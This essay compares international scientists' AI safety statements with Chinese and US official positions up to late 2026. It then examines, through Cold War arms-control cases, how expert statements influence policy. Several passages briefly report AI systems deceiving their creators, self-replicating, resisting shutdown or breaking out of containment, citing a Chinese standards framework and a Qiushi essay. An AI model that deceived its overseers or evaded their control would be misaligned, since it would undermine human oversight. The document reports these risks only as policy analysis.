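| Oxford (Ditchley Park), October 2023 | The four scientists above | Red lines that trigger an immediate shutdown when a system crosses them; a third of AI research spending for safety |
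| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | No AI that replicates or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its creators, or enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | An international body of AI safety authorities; evidence from developers that their systems won't cross red lines; global funds for research on safety and verification |
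| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Compulsory safety testing and monitoring; verifiable global red lines; systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | A commitment by states to prevent AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks; testing and delayed release under a legal compact; screening of synthetic DNA orders |

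The organisers' website lists 20 signers for Oxford, 25 for Beijing and 33 for Venice. Eleven people signed all three, so the statements are not independent of one another. The signers in Beijing included the head of research at ByteDance and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at Singapore's media and technology regulator, signed in Venice and is one of the few officials on the lists. No signer is listed as a serving official of the American or Chinese government, although Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, signed in Beijing and Venice.

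State-backed Chinese institutes co-hosted the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, and the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials at both. This is good evidence that the authorities permitted the meetings, since they could easily have prevented either one.

Some accounts make the series look more official than it is. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which reprints the Venice recommendations, Gardels writes that the first meeting was at Bletchley Park, where governments held their summit. The meeting was actually at Ditchley Park.

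The London meeting ran from 17 to 19 April 2026 at the Royal Society. Tsinghua AIR, an institute at Tsinghua University, published the full text in two languages on 27 May in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), so the June date on Tsinghua's English announcement can't be the signing date.

The English original and the official Chinese translation differ in places. In English, the scientists wrote that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. An English footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without a government's authorisation. These differences don't change the demands much, but a reader who compares the Chinese version with Chinese policy should check important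 phrases against the English.

The subject has also shifted. The Beijing and Shanghai statements are largely about AI systems that act against their makers. The London statement is almost entirely about people who misuse AI, and it mentions loss of control only once, near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". Governments tend to find it easier to condemn terrorists and criminals than to restrict their own companies, so they will probably agree more with the London statement.

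### China's official record

The highest-ranking Chinese text is Xi Jinping's speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. MIRI quotes him as saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control.

The conference's closing document, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), repeats that list almost word for word. People from more than 100 countries and international organisations attended, including business leaders and scholars, but a chair's statement is the host's summary, so it is evidence of China's position, not the attendees'. The statement also calls on leading AI companies to equip large language models with "necessary guardrails". Only a few of its fifteen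 points concern security, and most of the others are about innovation, open source, energy, jobs and access to AI for poorer countries.

China's foreign ministry had already used the phrase about human control in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which also proposed testing systems according to their level of risk and supported talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 the ministry released an action plan that called for a "widely recognized safety governance framework". The same weekend, Premier Li Qiang warned that countries must weigh AI development against security risks, according to The Star's *Human control in AI race* (2025).

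The most detailed Chinese texts come from lower-level bodies. TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0 warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping such material out of training data, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Version 3.0, published in September 2026, noted a "self-accelerating trend" towards AI that improves itself, listed disobedience and deception among the risks of models, and discussed industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or broke out of containment.

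Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the framework that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, China Daily reported. The commentary appeared on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator must have found it acceptable, but it is still a scholar's interpretation of the framework.

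China's stricter rules are mostly about content. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI. A provider must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. For models that can deceive people, replicate themselves or modify themselves, TC260 asks providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious. The requirements set no comparably exact limit for loss of control.

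### The American official record

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which promised to "remove red tape and onerous regulation". The plan also includes safety measures, which get less attention. It provides for government testing of advanced models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, supports research on how to understand and control AI systems, and would require federally funded institutions to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It doesn't discuss AI systems escaping human control as a danger to humanity.

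Later statements are harder to interpret because President Trump and his officials made many of them within a few weeks. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks between their governments on AI. Xi visited Washington in September.

Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reported that on 24 September, shortly before the main talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his new name for AI, "exactly where it is". He added "That is China's position also" and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. But in China's own account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The Chinese government's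 account is better evidence of its position than Trump's claim.

The White House then announced a regular dialogue on super intelligence and a communication channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the fact sheet, and *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

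Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and likening fears that AI would kill everybody to hoaxes, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera report. He also announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

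Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the officials' discussions with the president's public rejection of guardrails. The two are partly compatible, because a government can want an emergency telephone line to a rival and still refuse any limit on what its companies build. This seems to be roughly the American position in late 2026.

### Three accounts of one meeting

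Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

The Chinese government's website carries an account of the meeting by the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two men, and did not mention guardrails. The day after the meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said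 that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention such an agreement either.

A short official summary can leave things out without denying them, and the leaders may well have discussed everything this one omitted. But recording a joint position requires wording that both governments have confirmed, and on this evidence "minimum guardrails" doesn't qualify. The two governments have a much firmer understanding from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written before the autumn talks, called it the only concrete understanding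 on AI between the two countries.

### Three statements against two governments

The table compares the main claims and demands in the Beijing, Shanghai and London statements with official positions in early December 2026. A "limit" is a demand for something compulsory. The American marks are based on the 2025 action plan and on remarks by the president and his officials between September and November 2026. Executive orders outrank remarks to reporters, so anyone relying on the marks for testing should also check the orders in force, including the June 2026 order on AI.

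| Statement | Kind | Claim or demand | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Risk | AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes | Partly matched: Xi speaks of loss of control, not extinction | Contradicted: Trump likened such fears to hoaxes |
| Beijing | Limit | No AI that replicates or improves itself autonomously, seeks power or deceives its creators | Partly matched: TC260 lists some of these as risks but does not ban them | Absent |
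| Beijing | Limit | No AI that enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Partly matched: TC260 proposes keeping weapons data out of training | Partly matched: government testing for these risks, no ban |
| Beijing | Limit | Registration of the most powerful models | Partly matched: many public AI services must register, mainly to control content | Absent since January 2025 |
| Shanghai | Risk | Some AI systems already tend to undermine their creators' control | Matched: TC260's framework 3.0 | Absent |
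| Shanghai | Limit | Compulsory safety testing and monitoring | Partly matched: compulsory assessments, mainly of content | Contradicted: the accord with companies is voluntary, and Trump wants no change |
| Shanghai | Limit | Verifiable global red lines with an international body | Partly matched: supports an institution, names no red lines | Contradicted: Kratsios rejects global governance |
| Shanghai | Other | Develop AI that is safe by design | Partly matched: calls for built-in security in AI agents | Partly matched: supports research on control |
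| London | Risk | Non-state actors will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year | Partly matched: same kind of threat, no time limit | Partly matched: same kind of threat, no time limit |
| London | Risk | Loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems | Matched: Xi's speech of July 2026 | Absent |
| London | Limit | Testing and delayed release under a legal compact | Absent | Contradicted: the accord with companies is voluntary |
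| London | Limit | Compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | Absent | Partly matched: federally funded institutions only |
| London | Other | The US and China recognise a common threat and work together on prevention | Matched: Xi in September and November 2026 | Partly matched: a dialogue and an incident channel, but Trump resists closer cooperation |
| London | Other | Governments can evaluate models for cyber and biological risks | Partly matched: calls for technical monitoring | Matched: the 2025 action plan |

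Neither government's policy fully matches any of the seven limits. China's fully matches two of the four risks and partly matches the other two, so it agrees with the statements more on naming risks than on binding limits. This is unsurprising, because a leader can warn of loss of control without giving anything up, whereas a ban or compulsory delay would slow Chinese companies down and cost them money.

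The United States partly matches one of the four risks and two of the seven limits, about the same proportion of each, so the American column doesn't show the same pattern. Its matches depend on the subject. Wherever the scientists wrote about people misusing AI for weapons or cyberattacks, US policy matches at least part of what they asked for, except on the legal compact. On AI systems that escape or resist control, official policy is absent or hostile, apart from some support for research. An American reader could therefore cite the London statement, but not the Beijing one, as fairly close to their government's view of the threat.

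These counts are rough. I wouldn't expect two readers to agree on all 28 marks, because they might split the statements differently or disagree about what counts as partly matched. The mark for China on registration is especially debatable, because the Chinese rules serve a different purpose from the one the scientists had in mind. But reversing the result for China would require a Chinese text that imposes one of these limits outright.

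### The essay in Qiushi

In November 2026, the Qiushi essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. This went further than Xi had in public, and is close to the statement the scientists signed in Beijing in 2024.

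Qiushi is the theoretical journal of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. It publishes Xi Jinping's speeches as well as articles by officials and scholars. Its editors work for the Party, so an essay on a sensitive subject is unlikely to appear there by accident. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), said one such essay contained the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

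There is reason to doubt that the essay marks a change of policy. The journal explains and promotes the Party's thinking, but it can't issue a regulation or commit China abroad. Much of the essay's content was already official. Xi had talked about forestalling loss of control in July, and TC260 had written in September that AI's development might exceed human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that same month that policymakers had been preparing for such risks. The essay's language about human survival is stronger, but it came with no new limit on developers. When Xi met Trump in November, he repeated his formula about human control and, in Xinhua's account, did not mention survival.

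The journal's website has also carried a much calmer view. In June 2026 it reposted three essays from Hongqi Wengao, a sister journal, whose editors offered them for readers' reference. One of the writers, Yang Jianlei (2026), called panic about machines replacing humans a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement, and argued that AI is a tool for raising production, with no consciousness or will of its own. The Party probably lets writers disagree about extinction while it holds to the line on human control. If everything on the site were official policy, China would have completely reversed its position in five months.

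Even so, the essay makes it very unlikely that the leadership regards talk of extinction as unacceptable, which is useful to know when a Chinese scientist signs a statement that uses the word. Counting the essay as an official position would change China's first mark in the table from partly matched to matched, but would not change any of the marks for limits. It seems better to leave the mark alone and record the essay beside it until Xi, the State Council or a ministry says the same thing.

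### Two compilations without their scientists

Readers often find these quotations in compilations that include both officials and scholars. A simple test is to cross out the quotations from people who can't speak for a government and see what is left.

Wasil and Durgin (2024) used Chinese terms, such as those for "general AI" and "existential risk", to search for public statements acknowledging extreme risks by officials and by scholars likely to advise them. They said that the method was subjective and that they were not trying to describe the debate about how likely such risks are. The selection can therefore show that some influential people are worried, but not how many, or whether their government agrees.

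The study gives seven Chinese quotations on safety. Four come from scholars, including the warnings of a catastrophic intelligence explosion and of a superintelligence that sees humans as ants. The other three come from TC260's 2024 requirements, and two of those are about illegal content and socialist values. The only official quotation on long-term risk is a request that providers be cautious about models that can replicate themselves or deceive. The section on international cooperation draws much more on official policy, since four of its five quotations are from China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

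Of the five quotations on safety that the study gives for the American side, three are from members of Congress, one is from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and one is from Bengio, who works in Montreal and was testifying to a Senate committee. None is from the president or his administration, who conduct foreign policy. The study does quote the US AI Safety Institute on international cooperation, but the Trump administration renamed that body in 2025 and gave it a different mission.

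Wasil and Durgin also quote eight passages from what they call joint statements including representatives from the two countries. Five are from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, two from the Bletchley Declaration and one from a UN General Assembly resolution. Only the scientists' five passages mention existential risks, red lines and minimum spending on safety. The governments' three passages express concern about "issues of control", support international cooperation and list desirable qualities for AI.

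MIRI's memo is better supported. The October 2026 version has thirteen items, of which eight are official, four come from scholars and one is about China's AI safety association. The eight official items show that China's government has repeatedly mentioned loss of control and called for global rules. But only scholars use the words "extinction" and "existential" in the memo. MIRI is open about quoting "prominent figures" as well as the government, though a hurried reader may associate the strongest words with the most senior names.

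Paraphrases need the same care. In the July version of the memo, MIRI introduced Xi's speech by saying he had warned that AI could escape human control. In the quotation itself, Xi spoke of measures to forestall loss of control, which implies the danger but states it less starkly. By October, MIRI had dropped the paraphrase and kept the quotation.

The memo also allows a direct comparison, because it quotes two Chinese speakers from the same UN Security Council briefing on AI in July 2023. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, spoke for China and said that countries should stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and make sure that people could press the stop button. Yi Zeng, who was not speaking for China, said that there would be a risk of AI causing human extinction in both the short and the long term.

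## Test whether a statement influenced policy

Chinese scientists warned that people could lose control of AI systems before Xi Jinping said so in public. They may have persuaded him. The Communist Party may instead have encouraged the scientists to speak, as the Soviet party did when it collected 198 signatures against nuclear tests in 1957. Or the scientists and Xi may have reacted to the same event, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which alarmed scientists and officials in many countries at about the same time. Agreement between a statement and a policy fits all three explanations, so telling them apart requires evidence about how the policy was made.

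### Process tracing

The usual way to test whether a statement influenced policy is a method political scientists call process tracing. A researcher follows a single decision back through the people, meetings and papers that led to it, and asks at each step which explanation fits best.

1. Put the events in order. The date that matters is the day officials made up their minds, which may be months before they announced anything.
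2. Identify who carried the idea to whom. A statement doesn't reach a minister by itself.
3. Look for documents that only one explanation predicts, such as a memo in which a leader gives the experts' argument as the reason for a decision.
4. Ask what would have happened otherwise. If the government would have done the same thing anyway, the experts may have helped with the wording or the timing but not with the decision.

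The third step usually matters most, because evidence varies greatly in strength. Suppose a scientists' statement and a later government text both recommend early warning of AI accidents. The chance of this overlap might be 0.9 if the statement influenced the text and 0.7 if it didn't, since many people recommend early warning. The overlap then multiplies the odds of influence by only about 1.3. Now suppose the government text repeats an arithmetical mistake from the scientists' statement. The chance of that might be 0.3 with influence and 0.01 without it, which multiplies the odds by 30. These numbers are invented, but real evidence varies about as much in strength.

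Timing can rule out influence much more easily than it can establish it. A statement that reached a minister the day after she signed an order can't have caused the order. If it reached her the week before, it could have, but other things she read that week could have caused it too.

### How experts reach governments

| Channel | Example | Traces it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory post | In April 1958 President Eisenhower's science adviser gave him a committee's view on a nuclear test ban | Minutes and memos to the leader |
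| Private briefing | In May 1993 three physicists discussed the need for nuclear tests with the US energy department | Agendas, diaries, officials' recollections |
| Foreign colleagues | In 1964 American scientists urged Soviet scientists to support limits on missile defences | Travel reports, a participant's change of mind |
| Public pressure | In January 1958 Linus Pauling took a petition against nuclear tests to the United Nations | Opinion polls, officials' private remarks about the public |
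| Drafting | In 2021 a Chinese expert committee wrote ethical norms for AI | Successive drafts, names of the drafters |

The 1993 briefing is a fairly clear example of experts influencing policy. A 1992 law allowed the United States at most 15 more nuclear tests before the end of September 1996, if safety or reliability required them. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, von Hippel (2013) recalls that he and two other physicists, Sidney Drell and Ray Kidder, spent two days discussing whether the tests were needed with the leaders of the energy department and its weapons laboratories. Energy secretary Hazel O'Leary concluded soon afterwards that they were not. The physicists had direct access to the person who made the decision, but the account comes from one of them.

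Public pressure is the hardest channel to trace. Kraft and colleagues distinguish direct influence on a government's policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion around it. They think the Pugwash conferences arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence. An official who picks up an idea from the newspapers may not know where it started, so the lack of a document is weaker evidence against indirect influence than against influence through a private briefing.

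### Epistemic communities

The most widely used theory of expert influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

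Signatures alone don't show that an epistemic community exists under this definition. Several hundred people who sign one sentence about extinction from AI share a worry, but they may disagree about what would cause the extinction, what would count as evidence for it and what to do.

Haas argues that leaders who don't understand a technical problem, such as damage to the ozone layer, can't easily tell what their country's interests are. They ask experts, who interpret the problem as well as supply facts. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their interpretation becomes routine. To separate expert influence from ordinary politics, Haas and his fellow contributors compared a government's beliefs over time, and compared countries with and without an active expert community. Haas accepted that the distribution of power between states still limits how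 far governments follow experts.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the theory to nuclear weapons. In Adler's account, American strategists and scientists worked out the idea of arms control in the late 1950s and early 1960s. They argued that two enemies could make war less likely by limiting certain weapons, even if neither disarmed. The American government chose this idea as the basis for negotiations, it spread to the Soviet Union, and the two countries wrote it into their 1972 treaty on missile defences. Adler also found that the community consisted of several factions that agreed on enough to oppose the same rivals.

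Matthew Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to study the Soviet side. According to the catalogue summary of his *Unarmed forces*, he concluded that scientists and peace activists working across borders at times played a crucial role in encouraging moderate Soviet policies, because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. In later lecture slides, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) writes that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, whereas American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. He also lists causes that had little to do with scientists, including the rough equality of the two arsenals and the cost of the arms race to the Soviet economy.

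The main objection is that leaders pick the experts who suit them, as Chris Wright did for his climate review, so the advice may precede a decision without causing it. Adler's own account allows for this, since the American government did the selecting. Dunlop's (2011) research review, *Epistemic Communities*, gives examples of governments using experts to justify positions. The European Union and the United States defended opposite policies on growth hormones for cattle by relying on different groups of experts, who read the same evidence differently. In South Africa, a "counter-epistemic community" with a fundamentally different understanding of AIDS competed with the established one.

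Another critic, David Toke, argued that Haas credits experts with influence that belongs to interest groups and social movements. Dunlop accepted in a reply that the theory has trouble with these groups, but thought Toke had misread Haas as treating experts as superior to them.

Research has not yet settled the matter. Dunlop found 638 works that cited Haas's article, but few checked whether a group met his four conditions. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most studies look at scientists and a single case. Researchers tend to choose cases in which experts seem to have succeeded, so the literature probably exaggerates how often experts succeed.

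If a leader merely picked convenient experts, his opinion should be the same before and after he hears them, and he should stop listening when their advice becomes awkward. If the experts persuaded him, his opinion should change after he hears them, and he should sometimes accept conclusions he dislikes.

### Pauling's petition and the test ban of 1963

On 15 January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN secretary-general a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. They asked for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. Over 11,000 scientists from 49 countries eventually signed. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. On the day it took effect that October, the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced that Pauling had won the peace prize. Gunnar Jahn, its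 chairman, asked in his speech whether anyone believed the treaty would have come about by then if no scientist had kept warning of the danger.

Jahn's question is the right one, but he asked it rhetorically, and the order of events makes a simple yes or no unlikely. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The next month the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and in May 1955 the Soviet government included a halt in its disarmament proposals. Pauling did not begin collecting signatures until May 1957. The 1954 test alarmed both scientists and governments, and this common cause makes their agreement misleading as evidence that one influenced the other.

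American officials noticed the campaign. At a press conference in June 1957, Eisenhower remarked that the scientists' protests looked almost organised, which shows he was more irritated than persuaded. In March 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to announce a halt to nuclear testing before Moscow did because he was worried about world opinion. This is decent evidence that public pressure mattered. The petition was part of that pressure, but so were the fallout of 1954, reports of radioactive strontium in milk, and Soviet propaganda, and Dulles did not single out Pauling.

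The five years between the petition and the treaty further weaken the link. All three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis frightened the leaders of both countries. Anyone who credits the petition has to explain why it worked only after the crisis.

We can't tell from the treaty's terms whether the scientists' campaign or the problem of verification was responsible for them, because either could explain them. The treaty banned the tests that spread fallout, which was what the public feared most, and this fits the influence that Pauling's admirers credit to the campaign. But the underground tests it still allowed were also the ones that each side found hardest to detect from outside the other's territory.

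Historians disagree about how much each of these causes mattered. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the antinuclear movement, gives public protest much of the credit. Marc Trachtenberg treats the treaty largely as part of a great-power settlement over Germany, which the Soviet Union wanted to keep from acquiring nuclear weapons. Kai-Henrik Barth, in work that Kraft and Sachse survey, emphasises the new ideas that came out of the Pugwash conferences.

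The influence of one of those ideas is easier to trace than the petition's. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, a joint paper by American and Soviet scientists proposed an unusual device, a sealed automatic seismic station or "black box" that could record underground explosions without foreign inspectors present. About three months later, in December, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept three such stations on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year.

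Khrushchev may have taken the idea from his scientists, or Soviet officials may have let the scientists propose it first to see how the Americans would react. Even if the scientists did influence Khrushchev's offer, the offer did not decide the outcome. Washington wanted more inspections than Khrushchev would allow, and the 1963 treaty needed no black boxes because it didn't cover underground tests.

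### The Geneva experts and Eisenhower's advisers

Eisenhower's decision to negotiate a test ban is much better documented. Until late 1957, he had heard about testing mainly from Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, and from the weapons scientists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence. All three opposed a ban. Then, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, he created the President's Science Advisory Committee under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

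- On 17 April 1958 Killian told Eisenhower that the committee thought a halt would be to America's advantage, because the country was ahead in weapons design. According to the record of the meeting, Eisenhower replied that Teller and Lawrence had never entirely convinced him that testing had to continue.
- On 28 April he wrote to Khrushchev proposing talks between technical experts.
- On 1 July the Conference of Experts opened in Geneva, with scientists from four Western and four communist countries.
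- On 21 August the experts concluded that a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could police a ban, identifying most explosions of five kilotons or more.
- On 22 August Eisenhower announced that the United States was ready to negotiate and would suspend its tests for a year from the start of the talks, if the Soviet Union also refrained. He gave the experts' conclusion as a reason.

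The first two steps of process tracing give clear results here. The events occurred in the expected order, days rather than years apart, and the people who carried the ideas can be identified. Adler lists both James Fisk, who led the Western experts in Geneva, and Robert Bacher, another American delegate, as members of Killian's committee. The private and public records also agree. A leader may cite experts to justify a decision he made for other reasons, but he has less need to do so in a closed meeting.

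The Geneva text also differed from Pauling's petition because governments had appointed the experts and asked them only whether anyone could police a ban. Nobody had authorised them to say whether there should be one, so their answer wasn't an official position on that question. But it did remove one of the official reasons for refusing to discuss a ban.

The objection about selection has some merit. Eisenhower's reply to Killian suggests that he already doubted Teller and Lawrence, so the new committee may have told him what he wanted to hear. Adler's notes quote him as saying of nuclear war that there weren't enough bulldozers to "scrape the bodies off the streets". Khrushchev had also added diplomatic pressure by announcing his own halt to testing in March. Some kind of American pause in 1958 was therefore quite likely even without the committee. But Eisenhower seems less likely to have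 overruled Strauss on whether a ban was enforceable if no scientists of equal standing had been on the other side.

Later events are a good test of whether the Geneva experts influenced policy. In January 1959 the Americans presented data from underground explosions in Nevada the previous autumn. The explosions had produced weaker signals than the experts assumed, so the experts' network would confuse many more earthquakes with bombs. Physicists who opposed a ban also calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity would muffle it. These findings were awkward for the president, who had based a negotiation on the earlier ones, but in February 1960 he proposed banning only those underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of at least 4.75. This is a rare case in which policy followed technical findings twice, first towards a ban and then towards a narrower one.

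### Pugwash and the limit on missile defences

On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each country two sites for missiles that could shoot down incoming warheads, one around its capital and one around a field of its own missiles. Many participants and historians consider the treaty the Pugwash scientists' greatest success.

The scientists made the non-obvious argument that missile defences speed up the arms race, because the other side's cheapest response is to build more missiles. Defences also reward striking first in a crisis, because they then need to stop only the few missiles the enemy has left. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum that draws mostly on Evangelista's book, divides the claim of influence into four steps: American scientists developed this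 argument, they convinced Soviet scientists of it, the Soviet scientists took it to their leaders, and the leaders agreed to the treaty because of it.

There is good evidence for the second link. *Arms control physics* (von Hippel, 1989) reports that American scientists proposed a treaty limiting missile defences in conversations with Soviet colleagues in 1964. According to this case study, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January of that year but had become more sympathetic later in the year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. The published American arguments would have been less persuasive on their own, since they dealt with American interests.

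The evidence for the third link is weaker. The Soviet scientists knew people at the top, including members of the commission that dealt with arms control, but there is very little record of what the scientists told them. The leaders were at least paying attention. In 1967 they noticed that a senior scientist and a military official had disagreed about missile defence at a conference, and that December Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

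The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation began to accept the case for limiting missile defences in 1964. Three years later, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin angrily rejected the American proposal to limit them, because he thought that defending one's people was moral and attacking others was not. Soviet policy reversed between that summit and the opening of formal arms talks in November 1969, and the scientists' advice is one possible reason.

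Soviet leaders had at least two other possible reasons to sign the treaty. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control success to improve relations with the United States. Their technical advisers may also have concluded that missile defence didn't work, in which case the Soviet Union would give up almost nothing by signing. According to the case study, the leaders were about as likely to have lost faith in the technology as to have still been hopeful about it. If they had lost faith, they would have signed anyway, but if they were still hopeful, the scientists' argument probably mattered a great deal.

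The result is careful, but the study draws too strong a conclusion from it by calling the case a proof of concept that unofficial talks can have very large effects on policy. One reader objected in the comments that this conflicts with the author's even odds that the talks were unnecessary. The objection seems right, because a proof of concept needs a case in which the talks were decisive, and the author's numbers show only that Pugwash may have been decisive.

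Kubbig (1996) is more confident, and in *Communicators in the Cold War* credits Pugwash and the study group, which the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led on the American side, with a political success of historic significance. In Kubbig's view, the Soviet Union adopted an approach to arms control that had been quite alien to it. But according to the publisher's page for *Unarmed Forces*, many observers still think such movements had negligible influence.

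The best single document is a draft memo of 24 September 1972 that Evangelista found in the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He reports that Mikhail Millionshchikov wrote it to review fifteen years of Pugwash for the Academy's leadership. Millionshchikov said that governments had later examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out treaties, and he listed six agreements, including the one on missile defences. The memo is more credible because it was private and written only four months after that agreement was signed. But Millionshchikov was a leading figure in Pugwash and was reporting to the body that supported its work, so he had good reason to be generous about its influence. He would probably have written much the same even if the leaders had decided without him.

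Participants' memories have the same problem. Calogero (2014), a former secretary-general of Pugwash, describes its achievements in his talk *History and impact of the Pugwash movement* as "hard to document" but also "hard to deny", given the quality of the people who took part. Distinguished participants are evidence of access, but people with access can still fail to influence policy. Notes of a 1994 conversation with Evangelista record that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, writes that the privacy of the conferences continues to hinder research.

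The scientists' argument also had to influence the American government. American scientists testified publicly against missile defence, and in August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the American system. But *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and military advantage together when it negotiated the treaty. Nixon's signature therefore shows only that the treaty served enough of his purposes, some of which the scientists would not have shared, and not that he accepted their argument about stability.

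### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons for the rest of the year, and for longer if the United States did the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a halt.

von Hippel, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists in the early 1980s, describes what followed. In October 1985 he met Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, in Copenhagen. Velikhov suggested that if the American government wasn't interested in checking the Soviet halt, a private group might be. In May 1986 three Western organisations sent people to a workshop in Moscow. Only the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was in a position to go ahead, and it signed an agreement with the Academy at the end of the month. By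 July its seismologists were setting up the first of three stations near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

Gorbachev then had Velikhov brief the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. Many members disliked letting Americans in when the United States was offering nothing in return. Gorbachev asked whether the project should go ahead, and Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had answered that the Americans were already there.

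If the story is accurate, Velikhov and the NRDC influenced policy unusually directly, by creating a situation that the Politburo could have reversed only in public. But von Hippel heard it second-hand from the man it makes look best, and neither of them was neutral. Minutes of the Politburo meeting would be better evidence.

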